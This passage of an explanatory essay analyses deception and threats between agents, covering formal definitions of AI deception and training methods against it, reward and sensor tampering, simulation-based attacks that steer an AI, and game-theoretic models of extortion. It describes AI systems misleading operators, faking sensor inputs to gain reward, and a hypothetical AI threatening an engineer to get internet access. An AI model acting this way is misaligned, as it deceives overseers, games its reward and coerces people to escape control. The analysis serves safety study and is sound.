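Sahbane and colleagues apply the definition to a war game. S is strong with probability 90% and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends its position or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T gets 1 for attacking a weak S or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. T attacks only if S retreats.

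| | S acts honestly | S always defends |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a strong S | 3 | 3 |
| Payoff to a weak S | 1 | 2 |
| Average payoff to S | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Average payoff to T | 1 | 0.9 |

A weak S does better by defending, because it gives up 1 to gain 2. T still does best by leaving defenders alone, since nine in ten are strong.

When S is weak, all three conditions hold. If T were certain not to attack, S could act honestly and get 3 every time, which is more than 2.9, so S defends to prevent an attack. T acts as though S were strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak, so T has a false belief that S doesn't share.

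T's belief is false only in a limited sense, though. T may know that one defender in ten is weak, in which case its odds are correct, but the behavioural definition treats "90% likely" as "believes". This is awkward for persuasion under a committed rule. When an unreliable borrower passes A's lenient test, B acts as though A were reliable, so B counts as having a false belief even though it knows exactly how the test works. Comparing the two parties' probabilities separates the cases. A weak S knows that it is weak while T thinks it is probably strong, whereas an A that doesn't know its own type assigns the same 60% probability as B.

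An exact definition at least allows a program to check for deception. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways to train an S that doesn't deceive. The first removes the effect of S's action on T's decision during training, so that S has nothing to gain by misleading T. The second, shielding, tests each new policy against the definition and rejects it if it is deceptive. Both produced an honest S in the war game. In another game, S could earn something only by telling T which of three numbers had come up, and in one case in ten it could earn more by naming the wrong one. Shielding again produced an honest S, but with the first method S learned nothing, because honest information reaches T by the same route as lies. Shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible situation, which may be impractical in larger problems.

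### Bluffs, true statements and withheld facts

Like the weak S, a poker player who raises with a bad hand meets all three conditions if the opponent folds. Few people would think the bluffer did anything wrong, because the opponent agreed to a game that includes bluffing, but the bluff is still deception by this definition, and so is a bluffed threat.

None of the conditions requires a false statement, so showing B a misleading selection of genuine receipts also counts as deception. Starace and colleagues cite work in which language models used strategic phrasing to shift how people would interpret legislation while staying literally accurate.

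An agent can deceive by withholding information that it doesn't have itself. In *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) imagine an AI that controls whether a human commander sees an intelligence report, which the AI hasn't read. The commander wants to launch missiles only if an attack is coming, while the AI never wants a launch. If an attack is more likely than not, the commander would launch without seeing the report, so the AI reveals it in case it shows that no attack is coming. If an attack is unlikely, the AI withholds the report. If an attack is in fact coming, the AI has then caused the commander to act on a false belief that the AI doesn't hold.

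This 2022 paper defined deception without requiring intention, so its definition covers more cases than the later one. In one of them, an AI earns reward for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault. It gives its answer in coordinates so precise that its human operator can't understand them and has to guess. The AI gains nothing from a wrong guess, so the later definition would not count this as deception. But the operator is just as badly informed as if the AI had intended to mislead them, so a designer who wants a guarantee against misleading outputs may prefer the broader definition.

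### When intention is hard to establish

*AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception without reference to intention, as sending signals that systematically produce false beliefs and so change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Researchers can test for this without settling whether a model has mental states.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how judging by outputs alone can mislead researchers. A machine could flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and not admit it, which looks like deceit. But the second coin doesn't depend on the first, and nothing in the machine chooses silence because silence is advantageous.

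Shkolnikov suggests comparing two kinds of false report: denying a trade that took place, which protects the profit, and admitting to a trade that never took place, which gains nothing. A system that is merely inaccurate may favour either error, so favouring only the profitable one is some evidence that the gain from misleading people affects the system's choice. The comparison should use the model's scores for each possible answer, because language models often pick their words partly at random and may produce a low-scoring false answer.

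It can also be unclear what a model believed earlier. Suppose someone asks a language model to choose a number secretly and reply only "done", then later asks for the number. If the model runs without randomness until the final answer, its state up to that point is identical in every run. If the final answer is then sampled randomly, the number may differ between runs, but these differences can't come from different secret choices. So an answer that contradicts an earlier hint is not necessarily a lie about a number the model had in mind.

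Researchers can apply the intention test directly to language models by changing the prompt so that a suspected aim has already been achieved. Ward and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-4 in a 2024 paper. When told to make a user say "banana", GPT-4 gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped when the user had already said the word, but not when the user said "apple". GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it weigh harm more heavily. That is more plausible than the test's literal implication, which is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

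The test assumes that one can fix an outcome without changing anything else, which is hard with a system whose whole situation is set by its prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar problem with changing a model's beliefs. A prompt meant to do this may instead lead the model to play a role or give it a reason to mislead.

Even when it is clear that A intended to deceive B, it may not be clear who devised the plan. Shkolnikov compares some models to a person who deceives a listener by reading out a script that someone else wrote. It makes little difference to B whether A devised the lie or passed on someone else's, but anyone who wants to prevent the next lie needs to know which A did.

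### Messages, sensors and surroundings

An influencer can falsify a target's inputs in three places. Suppose B lends A a cheap tool as a trial, and will lend A the machine if A returns the tool. A keeps the tool but wants B to think A has returned it.

| Where A intervenes | What A does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Writes to B that the tool is back in B's yard | Looking in the yard |
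| Sensor readings | Makes the tool's tracker report that it is in the yard | Comparing the tracker with a camera |
| Surroundings | Puts a worthless replica in the yard | Picking up the replica and trying to use it |

A second camera would help against a faulty camera but not against the replica, because both cameras would correctly show something that looks like the tool.

Defences against false messages don't necessarily protect the other two places. *An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) describes game characters that rank what they hear by the speaker's record of honesty and by any conflicting evidence. In the paper's example, an officer, Aisha, tells her commander that an approaching enemy squad includes a spirit, which a ritual from a certain book can defeat. She doesn't mention that she got this from an unreliable source. Because Aisha has been accurate before,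 the commander gives the claim a probability of 15/16 and leaves to fetch the book. A better report from an informant would have overruled Aisha's.

The same characters treat what they currently observe as certain. Torres acknowledges that this rules out some misunderstandings, such as a character mistaking someone in plain view for somebody else. An influencer who could alter what the commander saw would therefore bypass the checks on honesty.

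Some agents also use their inputs to work out how much reward they have earned. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of their grid where the agent earns reward for the diamonds its camera shows in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a certain square, as if it had taped a small picture to the lens. It earns the most reward by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. A more capable agent might build what Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau call a delusion box, which surrounds the agent and its reward function and controls everything that reaches them.

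The agent tampers with the sensor if it tapes a picture of diamonds to the camera lens, and with the surroundings if it holds the picture up in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues count both as tampering because the camera image no longer shows whether there are real diamonds. The agent may know that the diamonds are fake and still receive reward for them.

If A puts the fake diamonds there, B's response depends on what its goal refers to. B will want them removed if it wants diamonds, but has no reason to object if it wants high readings. A simple reinforcement learner may not distinguish diamonds from high readings. A could train it to hand over machines by showing it a fake diamond each time it did so, and it might keep handing them over after A stopped showing it the fakes.

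As a remedy, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that remembers taping pictures to its lens then gains nothing from seeing them. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal the truth. It also doesn't stop an outsider from deceiving the agent. If A tapes up the pictures while B is switched off, B may believe the diamonds are real.

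### Why targets discount what they hear

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't verify it. B learns nothing from such a message when every borrower would send the same one. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed what happens when the two sides' interests partly agree.

Suppose A needs the machine for a job that will take anywhere from 0 to 10 days, all equally likely, and only A knows how long. B wants to lend it for exactly as long as the job takes, while A wants to keep it one day longer. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual loan length and the length it wants. If B believed whatever number A gave, A would add a day. B would then subtract a day, so A would add two, and so on. Exact numbers therefore can't work, but A can send a vaguer message. A says "short"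 for jobs under 3 days and "long" for the rest, and B lends for the average of each group, 1.5 or 6.5 days. With a 3-day job, A wants 4 days, which is 2.5 days from either loan, so both messages suit it equally well. A prefers "short" for a shorter job and "long" for a longer one, so it has no reason to lie.

No message with three or more categories would be stable here, and if A wanted the machine for at least 2.5 extra days, B could learn nothing from the message. B isn't deceived in any of these cases. A target that reasons well and knows the sender's interests will correctly discount a biased message, so lasting deception requires more than a biased message.

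Uncertainty about whether the sender is honest may be enough for deception to work. Suppose a third of reliable borrowers and a third of unreliable ones always tell the truth about themselves, and the rest always claim to be reliable. Of every six borrowers, three are reliable and say so, one is unreliable and admits it, and two are unreliable and lie. So three of the five who claim to be reliable are telling the truth, which is just enough for B to lend to them. The liars get their loans because B can't tell them from honest borrowers.

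The war game depends on the odds in the same way. If only 40% of signallers were strong and every weak one defended, T would attack. Weak signallers would therefore bluff by defending only two-thirds of the time, and T would attack half of all defenders, so bluffs would often fail.

Deception can also persist because the target's reasoning is limited. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence. A target that judges senders only by their past accuracy is also vulnerable, because a sender can tell the truth about small things for years and then lie once about something large.

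### When checking pays

A target can also stay deceived because checking would use too many resources. As long as others don't change what they do, the information itself can't leave the target worse off on average, so the target only has to decide whether a check is worth the resources it uses.

Suppose a fraction f of the loan records B sees are forged. As before, lending is worth 4 to B if the record is genuine and −2 if it is forged. B can always detect a forgery by calling earlier lenders, but calling them reduces its payoff by c.

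| What B does | B's average gain |
|---|---|
| Lends on every record | 4 − 6f |
| Checks, then lends if the record is genuine | 4(1 − f) − c |
| Refuses everyone | 0 |

Checking saves B a loss of 2 on each forgery, so it is better than lending without checking when 2f is greater than c. If a check costs 0.5, checking is worthwhile only when more than 25% of records are forged. At 10%, a check saves only 0.2 on average, so B does better to lend to everyone and accept that some of them are forgers. Above 87.5%, genuine records are so rare that B should refuse everyone without checking.

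Forgers will respond to how often B checks records. Suppose that a loan is worth 5 to a forger and a forgery costs 1 to make. Forging is then profitable only if B checks fewer than 80% of records. With enough potential forgers, neither side gains by changing its behavior when 25% of records are forgeries and B checks 80% of all records.

A fine of 5 for every forger B catches would cut B's checking rate to 40%, but 25% of records would still be forgeries. The forgery rate wouldn't change because it has to leave B indifferent about checking, and the fine changes neither the cost of a check nor what a check saves. Making checks half as expensive would halve the forgery rate. These results assume that A can't interfere with the check. If the earlier lenders are A's friends, B would only get more of A's messages by calling them.

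### Steering an agent with simulated copies

The most extreme form of deception through inputs comes from agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised agents. Yudkowsky's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (last updated in 2016) describes how a mind far more capable than any human could steer an AI that is too far away to receive its messages. The distant mind simulates many copies of AIs like the target and gives them the same experiences as the target. The target can't tell whether it is the original or a copy, and may conclude that it is probably a copy.

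Deceiving an AI about its inputs matters if the AI's goal depends on what causes them. Suppose the AI, B, wants to do whatever the people typing its instructions really want. If B decides it is in a simulation, it will conclude that the simulator is behind the typing, and may start to serve the simulator. B's goal is the same, but B now thinks the goal refers to the simulator.

Yudkowsky gives three conditions under which the attack would work by default:

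1. The AI reasons about the causes of its experiences in a way that includes the possibility that it is running inside a simulation.
2. The AI expects distant superintelligences to care about what happens in the region it can affect, and to use a logical decision theory. An agent with such a theory takes into account that its choice is correlated with other agents' predictions of that choice.
3. The AI's preferences can be redirected by changing its beliefs about its environment.

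The AI predicts that a distant superintelligence would run the simulations, and this prediction changes what the AI believes about itself, even though the superintelligence never touches its messages, sensors or surroundings. Yudkowsky therefore places the immediate harm in the AI's own model of the superintelligence. An AI that never thought about distant minds would be safe from this attack. The superintelligence runs the simulations because it expects the AI to predict that it will. It would prefer the AI to expect them without having to run them, but they would take few resources compared with the value of controlling everything the AI might later influence.

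Yudkowsky therefore suggests that most AIs should not think about distant superintelligences. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a companion article, admits that this would rule out questions a capable AI would naturally ask, such as why we see no signs of aliens. Another suggestion is to make the AI's behaviour depend partly on a direct input, such as a button its developers can press, so that a belief about the environment alone can't cause a catastrophe.

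Paul Christiano, whom Yudkowsky credits with noticing the problem, was less worried. In *We can imagine two regimes*, a comment on the article, Christiano (2015) distinguishes a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI makes a few errors because of its beliefs about simulations, and people can limit the damage by correcting them. He still thought it hard to ensure that a few errors would do no damage, because they could occur in many systems at once and last until someone stepped in. In the strong form, the AI is, say, 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano considered this a failure of learning, since an AI that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should have learned to stop predicting it.

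He also rejected giving every possible observer equal weight. Suppose B thinks there is a 1% chance that someone is running a million copies of it. If B weights each world by how many versions of B it contains, the copies get a total weight of 10,000 against 1 for the original, and B is 99.99% sure that it is a copy. If B instead keeps the probability of the world with the copies at 1% and divides it among the versions there, B is only about 1% sure that it is a copy. The argument therefore depends heavily on how an agent should reason about which observer it is, and philosophers have not settled this.

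In the same exchange, Yudkowsky asked whether the belief would be an error. If an AI can be steered only when it correctly predicts that distant minds are running millions of copies of it, those minds have a reason to run them. The AI could then be justified in believing that it is probably a copy, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would leave this one in place. The original is wrong if it acts as though it were a copy, but the odds it gives to being one may be right, and the distant mind may agree with them. Unlike ordinary deception, where B can discover that a record is forged, this case may leave the AI nothing comparable to discover.

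An agent that believes it is probably in a simulation need not act on that belief. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* describes a government that must fight a war or give in to alien demands, and asks an AI oracle which choice the president is more likely to approve of ten years later. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose makers favour the aliens and will reward surrender with a simulated president's approval, so it predicts that the president is more likely to approve of surrender. According to the post, the government's main mistake was to ask only about probabilities. If B is 99.99% sure that it is a simulated copy, but its choice matters a million times more if it is the original, then the expected stakes are about 100 times greater in the original's case, and B should act as the original. This reasoning helps only an agent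 that cares about those stakes, and the oracle cares only about predicting what it will observe.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses a related attack on an idealised predictor that considers every computable explanation of its observations and favours the simpler ones. The author used to think this wasn't really an attack, because if such a predictor took the simulators seriously, people should too. They partly changed their mind because the predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a physical computer, and so may give the simulators too much weight. An uneventful past wouldn't rule the simulators out, since they could wait for an important decision before interfering. The author still thinks the attack probably fails in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal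 of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about influencing other universes.

One commenter on that post suggested that an agent could protect itself by refusing to do what simulators want, which would leave them with no reason to simulate it. Another replied that an agent needs beliefs about the world to decide anything, including whom to refuse, and that the simulators may already have influenced those beliefs.

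## What makes a threat work

A threat can steer a target that understands its situation perfectly, whereas deception works only while the target is mistaken. B correctly judged the loan a bad bet but made it anyway because A threatened a penalty of 5. The threat required only that A could impose the penalty and that B expected to suffer it if it refused but not if it lent.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

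Most of the modern debate about threats goes back to Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Applied to the machine, A coerces B into lending if and only if:

1. A aims to keep B from refusing;
2. A communicates a claim to B;
3. the claim is that if B refuses, A will do something that makes refusing less desirable to B than lending;
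4. B finds the claim credible;
5. B does not refuse; and
6. part of B's reason is to make it less likely that A will do what it announced.

If B refuses anyway, A has only attempted coercion. The last condition excludes cases where B complies for some other reason. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity. Nozick's conditions also exclude brute force, since B makes no choice if A just takes the machine.

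Threats and offers have the same logical form. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a cure. Philosophers tell them apart by comparing the consequence the target likes less with a baseline, which is how things would have gone for the target without the proposal. A robber's victim who keeps her valuables gets hurt, which is worse than the baseline, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who turns down a holiday package goes without the holiday, as she would have anyway, so the seller has made an offer. In the same way, defying A's threat leaves B at -5, below the baseline of 0, whereas turning down a payment of 3 leaves B at 0.

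Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does a certain thing. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the target prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the owner has threatened him.

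Michael Gorr thought that if the target's preferences matter when the two baselines differ, they should matter in every case. But workers might prefer to be paid without working, and by that baseline an employer who says he will fire idle workers is coercing them. Alan Wertheimer used a moral baseline in every case. On his view, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the target worse off than they ought to be, and it coerces only if the target has no reasonable alternative to giving in. This makes it hard to explain how coercion could be justified. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is acting legitimately, but Kiener notes that many people would call the order coercive.

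The parties often disagree about the baseline. Armstrong's *extortion and trade negotiations* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Americans took the baseline to be that Cuba had no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the American blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the baseline may have been nuclear war, and compared with that, almost nothing either side proposed could count as extortion. Negotiators also try to move the baseline. For example, a negotiator can present a threat as a warning by saying that he is happy with the terms but may not be able to control his army when it arrives.

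Armstrong distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining by comparing the result of carrying out the threat with the default outcome. In a negotiation, each side implicitly threatens to walk away, but walking away only returns the other side to the default. An extortionist who carries out the threat leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The baseline doesn't affect B's immediate choice, which is between lending and refusing either way. But it does affect whether B benefits from a reputation for saying yes. An agent known for accepting good offers will get more of them and end up better off, while one known for giving in to threats will get more threats and end up worse off.

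### Deterring an act and compelling one

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make them do something. A's threat over the machine is compellent, whereas a threat to penalize B for lending the machine to a rival would have been a deterrent.

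Schelling explains the difference with cars. If B parks across A's path, B needs to do nothing more, and A has to decide whether to collide. To make B move, A must drive too fast to stop, so that only B can prevent the crash.

A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline that leaves the target enough time to comply. A compellent demand can also be less clear, since a minefield marks the line not to cross, while an order to "go back" leaves the distance unspecified. A deterrent penalty can be far larger than what it protects, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Compellent pressure often has to start before the target gives way, so the threatener must be able to endure it that long and stop it when the target complies.

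Deterrent and compellent threats both need an assurance that the target won't be punished if it complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the target believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Under a deterrent threat, each day that passes without punishment gives the target more reason to believe the assurance. It is harder to believe under a compellent threat, because a target that retreats one mile has little evidence that it won't be told to retreat another.

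The two kinds overlap. Getting someone to stop what they are already doing is closer to compelling than to deterring. By sending the fleet to blockade Cuba, President Kennedy gave a compellent threat some of the advantages of a deterrent, because the Soviet government had about 48 hours to decide whether its ships would seek a collision. Studies of international disputes have found that compelling succeeds less often than deterring, but successful deterrence is hard to count because nothing happens.

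### When giving in pays

A threat has up to three moves. The influencer makes a demand, the target complies or refuses, and after a refusal the influencer carries out the threat or lets it drop. Let d be what the demand costs the target, h the harm the influencer threatens, and q the threat's credibility. Complying costs d, and refusing costs qh on average, so complying is better when

q × h > d

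With a demand that costs B 2 and a penalty of 5, this gives the earlier cutoff of 40%.

The formula assumes that the target is safe once it complies. As Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, puts it, the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. If r is the probability that A would impose the penalty even after B complied, the condition becomes

(q − r) × h > d

At r = 20%, B lends only if q is above 60%. If A is equally likely to impose the harm whether or not B lends, B has no reason to comply, however severe the harm.

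Compliance can also invite further demands. If B expects one more demand of the same size after giving in, complying means losing 4 in total, and the threat works only if q is above 80%. If B expects two more, the total is 6 and no value of q is high enough. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) analyses a version of this problem in which a strong country would gain from a war with a weaker one. If the weaker country makes a single payment to buy peace, the stronger one has no reason to keep its word afterwards. If it pays in instalments, the stronger country does better to keep the peace as long as the remaining payments are worth more to it than a war. Some medieval cities bought peace from their neighbours with annual payments. The arrangement may break down if both sides are averse to risk and each payment makes the recipient stronger.

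Whether a threat is worth making also depends on the influencer's payoffs. Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives an example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that wipes out all of Bob's money, at a cost of $500 to herself. She demands $1,000 not to press it. By the formula, Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she would press it.

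Baumann compares the outcomes using three ratios:

- r₁, what Alice gains if Bob pays, divided by what pressing costs her: 1,000 / 500 = 2
- r₂, what Bob loses by paying, divided by how much more he would lose if she pressed: 1,000 / 9,000 ≈ 0.11
- t, the harm to Bob divided by the cost to Alice: 10,000 / 500 = 20

As a rule of thumb, he expects extortion to work well only if r₁ is above 1, r₂ is below 1 and t is above 1.

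The first two cutoffs have a simple meaning if Alice always presses after a refusal. Let s be the chance that Bob pays. Alice gains on average when 1,000s exceeds 500(1 − s), so s must be above a third. In general, s must be above 1 / (1 + r₁), so when r₁ is above 1, she can profit even if Bob is somewhat more likely to refuse than to pay. Bob should pay when the threat's credibility is above r₂ / (1 + r₂). When r₂ is below 1, a credibility of 50% is enough.

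| Version | r₁ | r₂ | t | Bob should pay if credibility is above | Alice profits if Bob's chance of paying is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.11 | 20 | 10% | 33% |
| Alice demands $10 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Alice demands $9,000 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 90% | 5% |
| Pressing costs Alice $5,000 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 2 | 10% | 83% |
| Bob has a counterthreat | 0.4 | 0.10 | 4.4 | 9% | 71% |

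Baumann uses the $10 demand to show that a threat needs little credibility when the demand is modest. But Alice would be risking $500 to gain $10, so she has to be almost certain that Bob will pay. If she demands $9,000, she has little to lose by trying, but Bob doesn't have much reason to give in.

His third condition adds nothing when the demand is for money. If the first two hold, the demand is worth more to Alice than what she loses by pressing, and the harm to Bob is more than twice the demand, so t must be above 2. The third condition can fail on its own only if what Alice wants is worth more than twice as much to her as Bob would lose by complying, and then she could buy it from him.

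The last row comes from Baumann's companion article, *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Bob now has a button too, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it when Alice presses hers, and his balance can go below zero, then Alice pressing her button in effect destroys $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his. Bob is slightly more willing to pay because he has more to lose, but the threat is much less attractive to Alice, who would lose five times as much by carrying it out. Baumann thinks the prospect of retaliation also made crude extortion pointless between the Cold War powers, since neither could sensibly demand money from the other under threat of a nuclear bomb.

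A counterthreat must also be credible. Once Alice has destroyed Bob's savings, he would have to go $1,000 into debt to punish her, so she may doubt that he would do it. Baumann suspects that people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. He also warns that others may not be able to tell an agent preparing counterthreats from one preparing threats.

### Why the target should believe it

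Alice has the same difficulty as Bob. Once he has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gains her nothing. Under causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best consequences from here on, she should not press it. If Bob knows that she follows this rule and cannot commit herself to pressing, he can ignore her threat.

In a footnote, Schelling describes a film scene in which a pirate has the same problem. The pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to make him say where some money is hidden, until his mate laughs and points out that the captive can't tell them anything if they cut his throat, and that the captive knows this.

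Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a lecture from 1959, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. Alice could use any of them:

- She could bind herself, for example by wiring the button to a timer that only Bob's payment stops.
- She could put up a forfeit. If she deposits $600 with someone who will give it away should Bob refuse and she fail to press, then pressing costs her less than backing down.
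- She could make Bob unsure what would be rational for her, perhaps by hinting that she would profit from his ruin.
- She could appear irrational, or be irrational.

The last two work well when the harm is large compared with the demand. Bob should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice would press out of spite, so she only needs to make him doubt her good sense a little.

Reputation can also give Alice a reason to press. If she expects to threaten others later, and pressing now would make each of them 10 percentage points more likely to pay, she gains an average of $150 per later target: a tenth of the $1,000 payment and a tenth of the $500 she would otherwise spend on pressing. Four later targets would more than repay the $500 she spends now. But carrying out threats also makes other agents less willing to cooperate or trade with her, and Baumann tentatively expects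 this to outweigh the benefit in most cases. Reputation may also lead Bob to refuse, because paying would attract other extortionists.

Alice can also carry out part of the threat and keep the rest in reserve. Schwarz and Sonin show that a blackmailer who can do this may be able to extract a steady stream of payments, even though carrying out the threat hurts both sides. The blackmailer can impose the harm in small pieces, or take a visible step that has a small chance of causing all of it, like firing a shot over someone's head. In earlier models by Shavell and Spier, the threatener can impose the harm only once. No payment is possible in those models if carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener and the threatener can't commit to it, even if the two sides go on dealing with each other forever.

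To see why, suppose Alice's button destroys only $20 of Bob's daily earnings, costs her $1 to press and works again the next day. She demands $10 a day. Both expect that after a refusal, Bob will pay again the next day if she presses, but never again if she doesn't. Alice will therefore spend $1 to protect an income of $10 a day, and Bob does better to pay $10 than to lose $20. Pressing the original button would use up the threat and protect no income. Pressing would also protect nothing on the last day if both know when the arrangement ends. Bob would therefore refuse on that day, so pressing the day before would protect nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, so Bob would refuse from the first day.

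Small punishments make this kind of extortion possible but not inevitable. If both sides expect Bob to refuse every day no matter what Alice does, she has no reason to pressure him, and their expectations are again correct.

Schwarz and Sonin use their result to explain why nuclear weapons have brought less political leverage than people expected in 1945. A country can use a conventional army a little at a time, but not a nuclear bomb. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found no evidence in a dataset of compellent threats that nuclear weapons make such threats more successful, though Matthew Kroenig has argued that nuclear superiority helps in a crisis.

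An agent can't carry out part of a threat in advance if the threat concerns the distant future. Baumann imagines an AI system that needs internet access to take over the world. It tells an engineer that if he doesn't connect it, it will find another way and kill him afterwards. The AI has much to gain and little to lose, but it can't carry out part of its threat now, and it would have no more reason to carry it out after taking over.

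### When each side can read the other's code

Credibility seems easy to establish between programs that can read each other's source code. If Alice's program contains an instruction to carry out her threat when Bob refuses, Bob's program can read that instruction, but it is less clear whether this helps Alice or Bob.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's code before either runs. A pair of programs is in equilibrium when neither player could do better by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players would both gain by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat. When the code is visible, each player can submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and cheats against any other program. Neither player can then gain by switching to a different program.

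Baumann asks whether threats have a similar solution and finds no obvious one. Bob's program might refuse all demands, and Alice's program would predict this and not threaten. But Alice's program might equally be one that always presses after a refusal, and Bob's would predict that and pay. The problem appears when each side can choose between a rigid program and a flexible one. The amounts show Alice's gain or loss first, then Bob's.

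| | Bob's program never pays | Bob's program pays if refusing would make Alice's press |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice's program always threatens, and presses if Bob refuses** | −$500, −$10,000 | +$1,000, −$1,000 |
| **Alice's program threatens only if Bob's would pay** | 0, 0 | Depends on how the programs are written |

The top right and bottom left cells are both equilibria. In each, one program is rigid and ignores the other's code, while the other is flexible and adapts to the rigid one. Alice prefers the first equilibrium and Bob the second, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players prefer cooperation to mutual cheating. If both programs are rigid, the players get the worst result in the table. If both are flexible, each program's choice depends on the other's, and small details of the code may decide the outcome. Theorists have found programs that look cooperative but cheat each other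 when each can read the other's code, and others that look set to cheat but cooperate.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* notes that programs able to read each other's code can still reach any Nash equilibrium of the original game, meaning any outcome in which neither side would gain by changing only its own strategy. They can also reach some other outcomes. So theory permits both the outcome in which Bob pays and the one in which Alice never threatens him.

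If only one side can predict the other, the advantage may go to the side that can't. Suppose Alice can read Bob's program but he can't read hers. Bob can submit a program that never pays, and Alice will see that threatening it is useless. If only Bob can read, Alice can submit the program that always presses. In both cases, the side whose program is visible can make a commitment that the other has to adapt to. An influencer who can read a target's program can find out exactly what penalty would move the target, but the target can also use its program to show the influencer that no penalty would work.

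This assumes that the readable side can commit. A person gains nothing from being perfectly predictable to an AI system if the system predicts that they will give in.

### Implicit extortion

An agent can threaten another without saying anything. If A makes something bad happen whenever B doesn't do what A wants, and B learns from experience, B may comply without knowing that A is responsible. Christiano calls this implicit extortion. In a blatant case, someone asks for $100 every day and launches a cyberattack whenever the target doesn't pay. A person would recognise this immediately, but a reinforcement learner might learn only that things go better on days when it pays. In a subtler case, someone organises a smear campaign whenever a company changes its product, and the company concludes that its customers dislike change.

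This isn't coercion under Nozick's conditions, because A doesn't tell B what it will do. But A still plans to make B worse off unless B complies.

The cost to A depends on how often B explores, meaning how often it tries something other than what has worked best so far. In Christiano's example, B has already learned to pay but refuses 10% of the time as an experiment. Each refusal costs A $500 to punish and does $150 of harm to B. Over ten rounds, B pays nine times and refuses once, so A's profit is

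9 × $100 − 1 × $500 = $400

B has no reason to change its behaviour, since paying costs it $100 and refusing costs it $150.

To generalise, let g be what each payment is worth to A and d what it costs B. Let c be what each punishment costs A and h the harm it does to B, and let ε be the exploration rate. Christiano's condition for profit is

(g / d) × (h / c) > ε

He calls the first factor payment efficiency and the second destructive efficiency. In the example they are 1 and 0.3, so their product is 0.3, well above 0.1.

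The exact bound is slightly stricter. A collects g in a share 1 − ε of the rounds and spends c in the rest, so it makes a profit when

(1 − ε) × g > ε × c, or g / c > ε / (1 − ε)

B keeps paying only if h is greater than d, so the cheapest punishment that works does only slightly more harm than a payment would. For that punishment h / d is almost exactly 1, which makes the product of the two efficiencies almost equal to g / c. If A can shrink its punishments to this size without making them less efficient, it can therefore profit when

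(g / d) × (h / c) > ε / (1 − ε)

At an exploration rate of 10%, the bound is 0.111 instead of 0.1, which makes little difference. At 25% it is 0.333, so a product of 0.3 passes the simpler test but fails the exact one. With that product, doing $100 of harm would cost A about $333, and over twenty rounds A would collect $1,500 and spend about $1,667. Under the exact bound, even a product of 1 isn't always enough, because A would only break even against a learner that refused half the time, though few learners can risk experimenting that much with important decisions.

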